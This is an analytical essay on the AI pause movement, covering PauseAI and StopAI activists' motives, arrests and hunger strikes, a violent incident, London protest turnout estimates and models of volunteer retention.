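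This doesn't prove that the groups fell out. None of the coverage explains why they marched separately, and some of the December placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", which would have suited PauseAI. Separate marches also let each group make its own demand clearly and still attend the other's event. The February coalition looks more like an alliance for particular occasions than a single movement with many motives. That is probably the safest arrangement for PauseAI, which needs large turnouts but would gain little from crowds who want something else.

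### Why fear alone predicts little

Fear of AI alone does not lead most people to join the pause movement. Many people are concerned about AI but few do anything about it, a difference that Social Change Lab calls a "mobilization gap" in its funding proposal on Manifund.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such gaps are normal. If a campaign wins something that benefits everyone, people who stayed at home enjoy it as much as those who did the work, so each person can leave the work to others. If everyone does, the campaign fails, even though they all want it to succeed. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

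A pause would be an extreme case, because it would protect everybody on Earth. Suppose that 100 hours of volunteering raise the chance of a pause by one in ten million, and that a pause would cut everyone's risk of dying from AI by five percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show the scale of the problem:

- The volunteer's own chance of survival rises by one in 200 million. For someone with 50 years left to live, this is worth about eight seconds of life.
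- Adding two children with 80 years ahead of them brings the family's gain to about half a minute.
- Across eight billion people, the same effect saves 40 lives on average.

So by this calculation, volunteering isn't worthwhile for people who care only about themselves or their family, however frightened they are. Even if volunteers were a thousand times more effective, 100 hours of work would gain the family only about nine hours of life. Volunteering is worthwhile only for people who also care about strangers, which may be why activists' accounts so often include love or duty as well as fear.

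Two activists describe the free-rider problem from experience. As a student, Schmidt assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they couldn't control, and that if someone did, other people would deal with it. He changed his mind partly because so few others seemed interested. Gould admits that 50 people close to politicians would achieve far more than "a maths teacher with no connections". But as far as he can tell, those 50 people aren't talking to Australian politicians about AI risk, so he does it himself. He initially put the chance of a treaty at only about 15%, and now puts it higher, but nowhere near 50%.

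For people like these, a lack of members is a reason to join a movement, the opposite of what Granovetter's model of crowds predicts. This motive could weaken as the movement grows. A new volunteer in Britain after the surge of September 2026 could reasonably think that other people were now dealing with the problem.

Olson argued that to overcome free riding, groups need to offer something that only participants receive. PauseAI can't pay most of its volunteers, but it can offer them friends, useful skills and relief from worrying alone.

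#### What psychologists have found

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), by Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, combined 182 results from earlier research on what predicts collective action. Perceived injustice, group efficacy (the belief that the group can succeed by acting together) and identity (how strongly people feel they belong to the group) each predicted action, even after allowing for the other two. Van Zomeren and his colleagues later added moral conviction, an attitude held as a matter of absolute right and wrong. A larger synthesis by Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren in 2021 found that it also predicted action.

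| Predictor | Average correlation in the 2008 paper | An account that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | 0.35 | The illustrator who says AI companies copy her work and replace her |
| Group efficacy | 0.34 | Miller, who expects people to see the danger and stop |
| Identity | 0.38 | The software developer who found people like himself in Brussels |
| Moral conviction | Not included | The PauseAI US staff who think advancing AI is wrong |

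A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.35, a predictor accounts for about 12% of the differences between people, which is respectable in psychology but leaves most of them unexplained. Many studies also asked people what they intended to do, and people do less than they intend.

The list doesn't include fear, and fear of extinction doesn't automatically lead to anything on it. An asteroid heading for Earth would terrify people, but nobody would feel wronged by it. People see AI as an injustice when they believe that particular companies are gambling with everyone's lives without permission. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that people's feelings about an injustice, such as anger, predicted action better than their judgment that it existed. This may be why even speakers who fear extinction spend so much time talking about the companies.

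PauseAI has a harder time appealing to group identity. Nurses and illustrators already belong to groups with shared interests, but extinction threatens everyone, and few people feel much loyalty to humanity as a whole. The 2008 paper found that identifying with a movement predicts action better than identifying with a disadvantaged group, so PauseAI may do better by making people feel like members of PauseAI than by appealing to them as humans.

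Group efficacy, the belief that the group can succeed, doesn't solve Olson's free-rider problem either. Someone who is confident that PauseAI will win has a good reason to leave the work to others. Efficacy probably matters because people who think the group will fail don't try, as the fatalism that da Rui and Fournes complain about suggests. People seem to need loyalty, anger or conscience as well before they feel they should help.

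### Reasons learned after joining

The reasons activists give may not be the reasons they joined. The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists for *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008) and found that many had mixed or weak views on abortion when they first got involved. Some had considered themselves pro-choice. A friend or a chance event brought them to a meeting, and their convictions grew as they took part.

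Something similar could easily happen in PauseAI. The jobs campaign is meant to attract people who are worried about jobs and introduce them to another worry. The organisation also gives chapters training material and guidelines on what to say. A volunteer who joined because of layoffs may be sincere when they tell a reporter about superintelligence a year later, but the interview won't show why they joined.

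Gould's reasons changed before he joined. In earlier comments on LessWrong, he described himself as a layperson, confused because some experts were terrified and others thought the risk was close to zero. He was sceptical about extinction but thought AI posed "huge problems" of other kinds, much like the half of his recruits who care more about other harms. Reading and private discussions changed his mind, and now he tries to keep his chapter's message on extinction.

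Another possible reason regular volunteers talk more about extinction than newcomers do is that people with other grievances leave sooner. Those who feared extinction from the start would then make up more of the group each year, even if nobody changed their mind. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking the same people for their reasons when they sign up and again a year later, which nobody seems to have done.

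## People who accept arrest or hunger for the cause

A few people in the pause movement have gone to jail or held hunger strikes for the cause. They differ from PauseAI's leading volunteers mainly in what they think works against AI, and they don't seem to fear it much more than those volunteers do. Some had already protested for other causes for years.

That comparison rests on very few people, only four of whom reporters have described in any detail. Even if those four were a random sample and all shared some trait, fewer than half of the people willing to take such risks might have it. If a dozen randomly chosen people all shared the trait, the lowest plausible share would rise to about 78%, but nobody has chosen activists to profile at random.

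### StopAI's founders

Guido Reichstadter, who is in his mid-forties, had taken large physical risks for other causes before he campaigned about AI. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the Miami-Dade County mayor's offices, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge.

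Reichstadter told Morgan that he first worried about very powerful AI in college, and that ChatGPT made the fear concrete. Zhou (2025) reported in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* that Reichstadter had owned a jewellery business in Florida and put a 20-year career on hold to campaign. Morgan's date of 2024 for his move to San Francisco is more likely than Zhou's date of 2022, because he moved after meeting Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, which didn't exist until 2023.

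He also left two teenage children in Miami, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. He says he is away from them because he wants to guarantee them a future. In the online interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, he said, "I can't live with myself if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster."

Kirchner, StopAI's other founder, was 27 in late 2025. He had been an electrical engineering technician and a neuroscience student, and moved from Seattle to start the group. Before that he organised protests under the name "No AGI". PauseAI US said in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, an EA Forum discussion, that one of them, outside OpenAI in February 2024, was legal and run mainly by PauseAI US. He doesn't appear to have campaigned for any earlier cause.

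Kirchner argued that nobody can prove a machine smarter than people will stay safe forever. His reasons were also personal. According to a press release quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence would amount to allowing the murder of "people I love as well as everyone else on earth".

Neither founder seems to have worked in AI safety research, and StopAI has treated AI safety researchers as opponents. Transformer reported that in 2025 a StopAI protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who also warns about extinction.

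### The first person jailed

On 22 February 2025, members of StopAI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the police told them they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have stopped much work. The protesters wanted attention, and the defendants later admitted what they had done and used their court case to get more.

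Wynd Kaufmyn was one of the people sitting there. She had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and was also a labour organiser there. She had come to the area as a graduate student at Berkeley, partly for its radical politics. She met Reichstadter and Kirchner at a pro-Palestinian protest at an air force base. They told her about StopAI, and she started going to its meetings.

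A jury convicted her in June 2026, although the Berkeley AI professor Stuart Russell had testified as an expert witness. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that the judge dismissed one of the four charges and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve. She went to jail on 14 August, aged 69, and is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

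Kaufmyn has given two reasons for taking part in the campaign. At a press conference before a court hearing in November 2025, she said she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Three months later she told Morgan that the real problem was corporations running the world, and that for her the campaign was about being "anti-establishment" and "anti-fascist".

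She may well believe both. But Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* explained that her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses someone who broke the law to prevent a worse harm. That gives a defendant good reason to talk about imminent extinction and leave out the billionaires. Her politics are also much older than her interest in AI, so they are probably the better explanation for why she was willing to join a group like StopAI, and her fear of extinction for why she thought this cause was urgent.

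Others have since taken similar risks. In August 2026, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The students outnumber the people profiled here, but almost nothing is known about them as individuals.

### The hunger strikers of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and stopped eating. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he gave a security guard a letter asking to meet the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he would continue fasting until Amodei agreed. Amodei never replied. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, then ended the fast because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

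Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, saw Reichstadter's hunger strike and began his own outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. He told Transformer that Gandhi's fasts had inspired him. He had also been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He argued that a company won't respond to a one-day protest, so activists have to pressure it "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He ended his strike on doctors' advice after a week.

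Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike and continued after Trazzi stopped. Much less is known about Sheremet than about the other two. Transformer mentions another hunger strike in India, so the usual count of three may be too low.

Trazzi is the only one of these activists known to have worked in AI research. His complaint about PauseAI was practical, and he could act on it without breaking with the organisation, because sitting outside an office without eating is generally legal. Fasting for weeks is also more dangerous than spending a week in jail. Being willing to suffer for the cause is therefore different from being willing to break the law, though Reichstadter is willing to do both.

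### The crisis of November 2025

In November 2025 StopAI warned the police and AI companies that Kirchner might be dangerous. At an earlier planning meeting, he had objected to talking less about extinction, a change that the group's newly elected leader, Matthew Hall, wanted. Kirchner walked out, came back later and asked for access to the group's money. Hall says that when he refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head and then told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

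Kirchner apologised, but StopAI expelled him. On 21 November he missed a court hearing and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day. On 22 November StopAI named him publicly and said it had feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

Accounts differ on how specific the threat was. Goldman reported that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". Members of StopAI told Morgan that they knew of no specific threats. Soon after the lockdown, City Journal wrote that it was unclear whether a man reported near one of the offices was Kirchner. It also repeated StopAI's statement that he had wanted the money for a weapon, while Morgan later reported only that he had asked for the money.

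The assault and the expulsion are the best-supported parts of the story, although the evidence comes mainly from Hall and other members. Kirchner has apparently not given his own account. Nobody has reported any attack by him since, and when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, no one in StopAI had seen him. At a press conference that day, she asked him on the livestream to get in touch.

His friends told Morgan that he had been under a lot of stress and was consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister. These are their impressions of him, and don't establish why he acted as they say he did or what he intended.

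StopAI now says it removed both founders in 2025. Morgan reported that Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes, before his hunger strike and the crisis. By Kaufmyn's trial, Gazetteer SF was again describing him as affiliated with the group.

### How they compare with other volunteers

**Experience of civil disobedience.** Reichstadter had far more experience of civil disobedience than almost anyone in PauseAI, most of whose first volunteers had never campaigned. Kaufmyn had been an organiser for decades, though it is not clear whether she had broken the law before. Kirchner is not known to have broken the law at a protest before he co-founded StopAI, and Trazzi is not known to have done so at all. Inexperienced people can get arrested too. Hardly any of the Extinction Rebellion defendants whom Saunders and colleagues watched in court had a previous conviction for protest. Experience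 may matter most for the person who goes first. Reichstadter already knew he could go two weeks without food, and Trazzi had Reichstadter's example to follow.

Expecting disaster soon may be necessary for someone to risk jail over AI, but it clearly isn't enough. Kaufmyn's timeline of "one to three years" is very short, but Laiba Rehman, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity within perhaps two years, hands out leaflets and gives talks for PauseAI. Joseph Miller, who considers a 10% chance of extinction somewhat optimistic, runs an organisation that obeys the law.

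**Freedom from job and family.** Kaufmyn is divorced and retired from teaching, so a criminal record can't end her career. She fits the pattern in Extinction Rebellion, where people aged 56 and over made up a larger share of those charged than of participants. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of "young disillusioned men and women" who give up their careers to fight AI, which fits her less well. Reichstadter had a business and two children at home, both reasons to stay in Florida, but he treats his children as the reason to go. Parents in PauseAI also cite their children as a reason to act, but most of them fit their activism around the family.

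**Social ties.** KQED reported that StopAI consisted mostly of a small group of people who had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. PauseAI's volunteers often meet only online at first. McAdam found that friends mattered in Freedom Summer, so we would expect close ties among people who risk arrest together. But we can't tell whether living together made StopAI's members more committed, because people who were already committed had moved across the country to live and work together. The hunger strikers had looser ties. Trazzi started after seeing a stranger's protest, and Sheremet and Reichstadter encouraged each other by video call from different continents.

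#### Why the founders left PauseAI

Both founders of StopAI came from PauseAI, and Holly Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." They had quarreled over illegal action, so the activists seem to have split according to their beliefs about tactics. Elmore agreed with the founders about the danger, and in a 2024 documentary she held up a sign that read "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI".

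Temperament may have played a part too. Reichstadter had fasted for the climate and occupied a bridge in a protest over abortion, so he was probably never going to be satisfied with writing to politicians, whatever the cause. But he had also concluded that civil resistance works in general, which gave him a reason to use it again. His record fits both explanations. Kirchner is harder to explain, because he took part in at least one protest on PauseAI US's terms before he chose a different approach.

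If PauseAI's rule makes everyone who wants to block a door leave, the volunteers who remain will seem cautious and law-abiding, even if the movement also attracts bolder people. The rule also concentrates those bolder people in a much smaller group, StopAI. Its press conferences in 2026 drew about 20 members, so one person's conduct can change the whole organisation's reputation.

### Instability or reasoning?

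Critics say that warnings of extinction push vulnerable people towards extreme acts. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even if nobody calls for violence. Some people close to StopAI partly share this worry. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, asked campaigners to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027.

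The activists answer that they are acting sensibly on what they believe. Kaufmyn asked reporters what they would do if they believed, as she does, that extinction could come within a few years. She and her co-defendants had decided, "with heavy hearts and fear", to do everything they could. They point out that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at up to 20%.

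This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality, because someone who believes the risk is that large and thinks a week in jail will help reduce it has a reason to accept the jail time. The claim that going to jail helps is weaker. StopAI's blockades led to a trial that the national press covered, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference on the day the trial opened. The evidence on hunger strikes is no better. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter who had reviewed research on protests thought that many effective altruists underrate protests, but was "very uncertain" whether the findings applied to hunger strikes.

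Kirchner's case doesn't prove the critics right either. By Kaufmyn's account, all three defendants believed there was a credible risk of extinction within a few years, but only one is accused of violence, and his own colleagues reported him. StopAI also says that the man later charged with attacking Sam Altman's home asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and that it told him yes. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, argues that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Nobody has tested that, and she would probably say so anyway. The critics haven't tested their claim about extinction warnings either.

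Hall still felt obliged to give the warnings, but he had his own reason for toning them down, the change that Kirchner had walked out over. He had noticed that when people get too scared, "they just kind of shut down".

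## How many are active, and how many only follow

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but very few people anywhere campaign regularly to stop it. The best figures come from Britain, where PauseAI UK had about 20 core volunteers in the spring of 2026 and perhaps 100 people who would reliably turn up when asked. Nearly all the numbers are organisers' estimates, and they go out of date quickly.

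### Followers and sign-ups

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026. In its poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. That 64% is more than 170 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Believing AI is developing too fast is a weaker opinion than wanting a halt.

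Signing up takes a little more effort than answering a poll. In September 2026, Foot reported tens of thousands of British sign-ups, by far the largest number anyone has given for a PauseAI chapter, but it isn't clear what those people signed up to do.

Before that, the largest group with a definite count was PauseAI's Discord server, which had "over 1500 people" according to an undated web page listing PauseAI's teams. The page probably dates from 2024 and almost certainly predates December 2025, because it shows Maxime Fournes in charge of welcoming newcomers and not yet running the organisation. The server may have grown a lot since then.

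The number of members on a Discord server is a poor measure of support. It includes journalists, critics and people who visited only once, and it leaves out supporters who don't use Discord.

In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote of "thousands of supporters and volunteers", without counting the two groups separately. Their evidence included an early 2026 campaign around an AI summit in India, in which twelve chapters produced thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. One person can write to several politicians, so there were probably fewer participants than emails.

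### Volunteers, members and staff

About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI in mid-2026. Far fewer were doing regular work. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK estimated that spring that about 20 people in Britain spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes. He thought maybe another 100 would fairly reliably join an event or action when prompted.

No one has published a similar estimate for the whole federation, but the British figures give a rough idea. If all fifteen or so national groups had been as large as the British one, PauseAI would have had about 300 core volunteers and 1,500 reliable participants. The real totals were probably lower, because London has more PauseAI members than any other city, according to the British chapter, and some of the other national groups had only just started. France may be an exception, since its chapter had more than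 a hundred paying members by mid-2026 and had launched ten local groups since December. Paying for membership shows more commitment than joining a chat server.

PauseAI's conferences give another indication of how many committed volunteers it has. About 60 volunteers from around the world attended its London conference in June 2025, and about 80 attended the one in Brussels in February 2026, an increase of about a third. Over the same period, the crowd at PauseAI's London protests grew at least fourfold, though with the help of other groups. The number of committed volunteers may therefore be growing more slowly than the number of marchers, but conference attendance also depends on how many people a small organisation can afford to host.

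Comparisons between countries are difficult because groups expect different amounts of work. In April 2025, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* advertised for volunteers who could give five to ten hours a week. Someone who only just met Miller's threshold would do less in a month than these leaders were asked to do in a week. The advertisement also announced plans to expand local organising rapidly, but it is unclear how many local groups PauseAI US now has.

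Paid staff are scarce. PauseAI US had three employees in mid-2026: Holly Elmore, Felix De Simone and Alvaro Cuba. Cuba gave the number in a comment under the funding appeal. PauseAI's central organisation had only two contractors when it prepared its 2025 conference. It has since hired an executive team and several country organisers, and the French chapter pays its own staff. Da Rui and Fournes put the cost of keeping the executive team and holding two conferences a year at $300,000, which can't pay for many people. The British chapter was spending about £100,000 a year in total, including staff.

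The table orders these figures from the least demanding kind of involvement to the most. They come from different countries and dates, so dividing one row by another would not give a true drop-out rate.

| Kind of involvement | Number | Where | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI is developing too fast | 64% of adults | United States | October 2026 |
| Signed up to the campaign | Tens of thousands | Britain | September 2026 |
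| On PauseAI's Discord server | Over 1,500 | Worldwide | Probably 2024 |
| Applied to volunteer | About 200 a month | Worldwide | Mid-2026 |
| Pays for membership | More than 100 | France | Mid-2026 |
| Reliably takes part when asked | Perhaps 100 | Britain | Spring 2026 |
| Gives over three hours a month | About 20 | Britain | Spring 2026 |
| Works for PauseAI US | 3 | United States | Mid-2026 |

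### London's protests from 2023 to 2026

London has the longest record of turnout. Only Miller and Alistair Stewart took part in PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023. About 20 people came to a protest that November, and about as many came to one in May 2024. A commenter who discussed the figures with Miller online estimated that about 75 people came in June 2025, while Transformer wrote of "just a few dozen" at a protest that summer. On the day of the joint march in February 2026, PauseAI announced that more than 300 people had taken part.

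The latest figure is the least certain. Mills reported that around 1,000 people attended PauseAI's rally on 21 November 2026, a number that may well have come from PauseAI, which described the rally as its largest to date. The following day, the Turkish news agency Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* described the crowd only as "hundreds", which could mean 300 people or 900, so it doesn't settle whether the higher figure is right. The crowd was probably the largest PauseAI had gathered by itself.

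In spring 2026, PauseAI UK said that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. The last column below shows how a movement that began with 20 people in November 2023 would grow at that rate.

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Expected if turnout doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind's office | 2 | — |
| November 2023 | London | About 20 | 20 |
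| May 2024 | A government department | About 20 | 36 |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind's office | A few dozen, or about 75 | 131 |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, with Pull the Plug | About 300 | 290 |
| 21 November 2026 | The BBC to Downing Street | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 | 706 |

The curve almost exactly matches turnout at the February 2026 march but is well above turnout at the earlier protests. Actual turnout stayed flat, rose somewhat, and then jumped when PauseAI partnered with another group.

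### Does turnout double every seven months?

Turnout grew from 300 at the February event to 1,000 at the November event, which is 1.74 doublings in nine months. That is one doubling every 5.2 months, faster than PauseAI UK had claimed.

The answer depends heavily on which numbers are used, because many of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug. PauseAI UK said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 marchers came with PauseAI.

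| February 2026 | November 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 150, PauseAI's half of the march | 1,000 | 3.3 months |
| 300, the whole march at its peak | 1,000 | 5.2 months |
| 150, PauseAI's half of the march | 500 | 5.2 months |
| 500, everyone who came during the day | 1,000 | 9 months |
| 300, the whole march at its peak | 500 | 12.2 months |

A group that doubled every 3.3 months would grow about twelvefold in a year, and one that doubled every 12.2 months would almost double. Each of the five rows fits something a journalist or organiser has reported. One marcher guessed that only a quarter of the February crowd had come through PauseAI, which would widen the range further.

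The commenter raised this problem in spring 2026, months before the November rally. They wanted PauseAI UK to keep its funding, but thought its chart wrongly compared February attendance, which included Pull the Plug's supporters, with 227 online sign-ups, which covered only PauseAI's. Pull the Plug had its own sign-up page, so the chart made it look as though more people had come than had signed up. The commenter counted roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 people who had come to ask for a pause at four protests over two and a half years, and did not see a clear exponential trend.

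Miller accepted most of this. He replied that he had never meant seven months as a precise figure, and that the chart's main point was that protests were growing at an increasing rate. He thought 150 was a bit low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many marchers supported both groups. The 300 was also uncertain, because people kept arriving and leaving and, for the first time at one of the chapter's protests, nobody could see the whole crowd at once. He said the chapter usually counts the largest number present at one time, and he considered 300 reasonably conservative compared with Pull the Plug's estimate of 500.

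He also said that an unusually small protest in February 2025, which the table omits, was small because he had been busy and put much less work into it, and that turnout always depends heavily on how much work the organisers do. This is believable, but it weakens PauseAI UK's case that its numbers will grow because AI's abilities are growing. If one organiser's busy month can shrink a protest, part of the growth since 2023 must come from the chapter having more organisers.

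The November rally can't settle the dispute. If the February crowd of 300 had kept doubling every seven months, about 730 people would have come in November. Starting from PauseAI's 150, the same trend gives about 370. "Hundreds" could describe either figure. The September surge in sign-ups, which followed a run of alarming news, also came between the two events. Miller told Foot that the group had grown "pretty steadily" for three years until everything changed within a week. We can't infer much about growth in an ordinary year from a jump like that.

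#### What the growth rate would mean

PauseAI UK has built plans on the argument about doubling times. In one of its hopeful scenarios, protests double every seven months until an AI disaster frightens the public. A million people then march through Westminster, and the prime minister opens negotiations for a pause. The commenter calculated that at that rate London's protests would reach only about 10,000 people by February 2029, so the disaster would have to multiply the crowd a hundredfold. The commenter gave the trend a 50% chance of continuing, a suitable disaster 10%, and a government response 10%, for a combined chance of 0.5%.

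Miller objected that the last two numbers shouldn't simply be multiplied, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He also put the chance of a disaster at about 30%. If we assume, for illustration, that the government would respond to one half the time, the scenario's probability rises to 7.5%. Miller is right about the arithmetic, but his version depends even more on a disaster and even less on the steady growth of PauseAI UK.

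The chapter also aims to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers. Starting from 20, that would take nine doublings, or a little over five years at seven months each. Miller gave it a 20% chance of happening before AI transforms the world, or around 50% if the chapter had ten staff. He would count anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at protests. His estimate of 20 current volunteers excluded time at protests, so the chapter may already have more than 20 by the target's definition.

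### Where sympathisers drop out

Generally, nearly all of a movement's sympathisers drop out before a protest begins. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured how many dropped out at each step by interviewing people in a community near Amsterdam before and after a demonstration in The Hague. The Dutch peace movement held the demonstration in October 1983 to oppose plans to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands.

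They reasoned that a sympathiser turns into a demonstrator only if the movement reaches them, they decide to go, and nothing stops them on the day. The approximate results were:

| Step | Share of everyone interviewed | Share of those at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the demonstration | 75% | — |
| The movement had reached them | 60% | 4 in 5 |
| Intended to go | 10% | 1 in 6 |
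| Went | 4% | 2 in 5 |

The sample had only a little over a hundred people, so 4% is about five demonstrators. But around half a million people went to The Hague that day, which was also close to 4% of the Dutch population. The largest drop in numbers came when sympathisers who knew about the demonstration decided whether to go. Many who decided to go then stayed at home.

PauseAI's overall losses are far greater. If 4% of Britain's roughly 55 million adults had joined the November rally, the crowd would have been about 2.2 million. The highest estimate of its actual size is 1,000. But most protests in any country would look tiny beside the one in The Hague, which was one of the largest in Dutch history and followed years of groundwork by churches, trade unions and political parties.

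It is fairer to compare one step at a time, and PauseAI does rather well at getting people who sign up to attend. The commenter recalled that just over 100 people had signed up for the June 2025 protest and about 75 came. In February 2026, 227 people signed up with PauseAI and at least 150 marched, if its half of the crowd is the right figure. That would be two-thirds or more, compared with two-fifths of those who intended to go in the Dutch study. These PauseAI rates are too high, because some of the marchers had surely not signed up. The two groups also differ, since filling in an online form shows more determination than telling an interviewer that you plan to go.

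We can check the earlier steps only roughly. In the Dutch study, about one in fifteen of the people the movement had reached went to The Hague. At that rate, PauseAI would have needed to reach about 15,000 people to get 1,000 marchers. At best, one in twenty of September's sign-ups came to the November rally, which is only slightly below the Dutch rate. If 60,000 people signed up, one in sixty came. PauseAI should beat the Dutch rate, because people who have just signed up to a campaign should be keener than ordinary sympathisers.

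Even so, the comparison suggests that PauseAI's main weakness is that it reaches too few people. The Dutch peace movement reached four out of five of its sympathisers. PauseAI UK, with about 20 core volunteers in the spring, could have contacted only a small fraction of the millions of British adults who worry about AI. It doesn't seem to lose an unusual share of the people it does reach. Da Rui and Fournes also blame a lack of capacity rather than a lack of willing people.

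A poll could distinguish between these explanations by asking worried people whether anyone had ever invited them to an AI protest. If almost all said no, PauseAI would need more organisers and more partners with large mailing lists. If many had ignored an invitation, better publicity wouldn't help much, and the group would have to find out what put them off.

### Who counts as a member?

Who counts as a member of PauseAI became a serious question in April 2026, when a 20-year-old from Texas was accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home on 10 April and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Goldman quoted one from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI denied that he had ever been a member.

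*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout for him. He appeared in court on 8 July, and a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, where a judge would decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). No court had yet decided whether he was guilty.

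Whether he was a member depends on the definition. He had joined a chat server but is not known to have done any work for the group, so he was at most a supporter. He posted 34 messages in two years, or about one every three weeks. That is very little compared with a volunteer, but many people who join online forums never post, so he may have been more active than the typical person on the server.

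PauseAI had used the word "member" loosely. On its old page about teams, it made the onboarding team responsible for welcoming "new members who join through Discord", by newsletter or through a form. On that wording, everyone who entered the server was a new member. Elmore treated membership as starting later in the process. She told Goldman that the man had used a public, global server separate from PauseAI US's organising channels, and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". She also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers. It can do that for people who take on a role, but hardly for everyone who clicks a public link.

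By mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes were using a stricter definition of membership that required signing a code of conduct. A signature is a sensible boundary because it shows that a person knows the rules and has agreed to them, including the rule against violence, though it can't guarantee that the person will follow them.

PauseAI can't reasonably count everyone on its server to look large and then exclude them when one of them embarrasses it. Critics who dismiss PauseAI as a few hundred activists shouldn't then count the accused man as a member, because he only joined the chat. Under either definition, the problem will grow with the movement, because any group of tens of thousands of people is likely to include a few who commit violent crimes, whatever the group believes.

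## Why volunteers stay, leave or burn out

PauseAI's organisers believe that volunteers stay when they make friends in the group, have a role of their own and can see that the group achieves something. Volunteers leave because they get busy, hear nothing back from politicians, need paid work, quarrel with colleagues or can no longer bear to think about the subject. No pause group appears to publish how many of its volunteers leave, and nearly all the first-person accounts come from people who stayed, so nobody can say which reasons matter most.

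### Why leaving matters as much as joining

In mid-2026, 200people applied to volunteer across PauseAI each month. Suppose that this continues, that 10% of applicants become active, and that 10% of active members leave each month (both percentages are invented for illustration). The group gains 20 active members a month whatever its size, but it loses more as it grows. Once it has 200 active members, it also loses 20 a month and stops growing. If 20% leave each month, it stops growing at 100.

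| | 10% leave each month | 20% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 10 months | 5 months |
| Active members after a year, starting from none | 144 | 93 |
| Size at which the group stops growing | 200 | 100 |
| Members at that size with at least a year's experience | 56 | 7 |

Halving the leaving rate doubles the size of the group but gives it eight times as many experienced members. PauseAI depends on experienced volunteers to train new ones, so the number of experienced members may matter more to it than the total. Persuading twice as many applicants to become active would also bring the second group up to 200 members, but only 14 of them would have a year's experience.

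By the same arithmetic, a surge could fade within months. Half of the people who became active in mid-September 2026 would be gone by early April 2027 if 10% of those remaining left each month, and before Christmas 2026 if 20% did.

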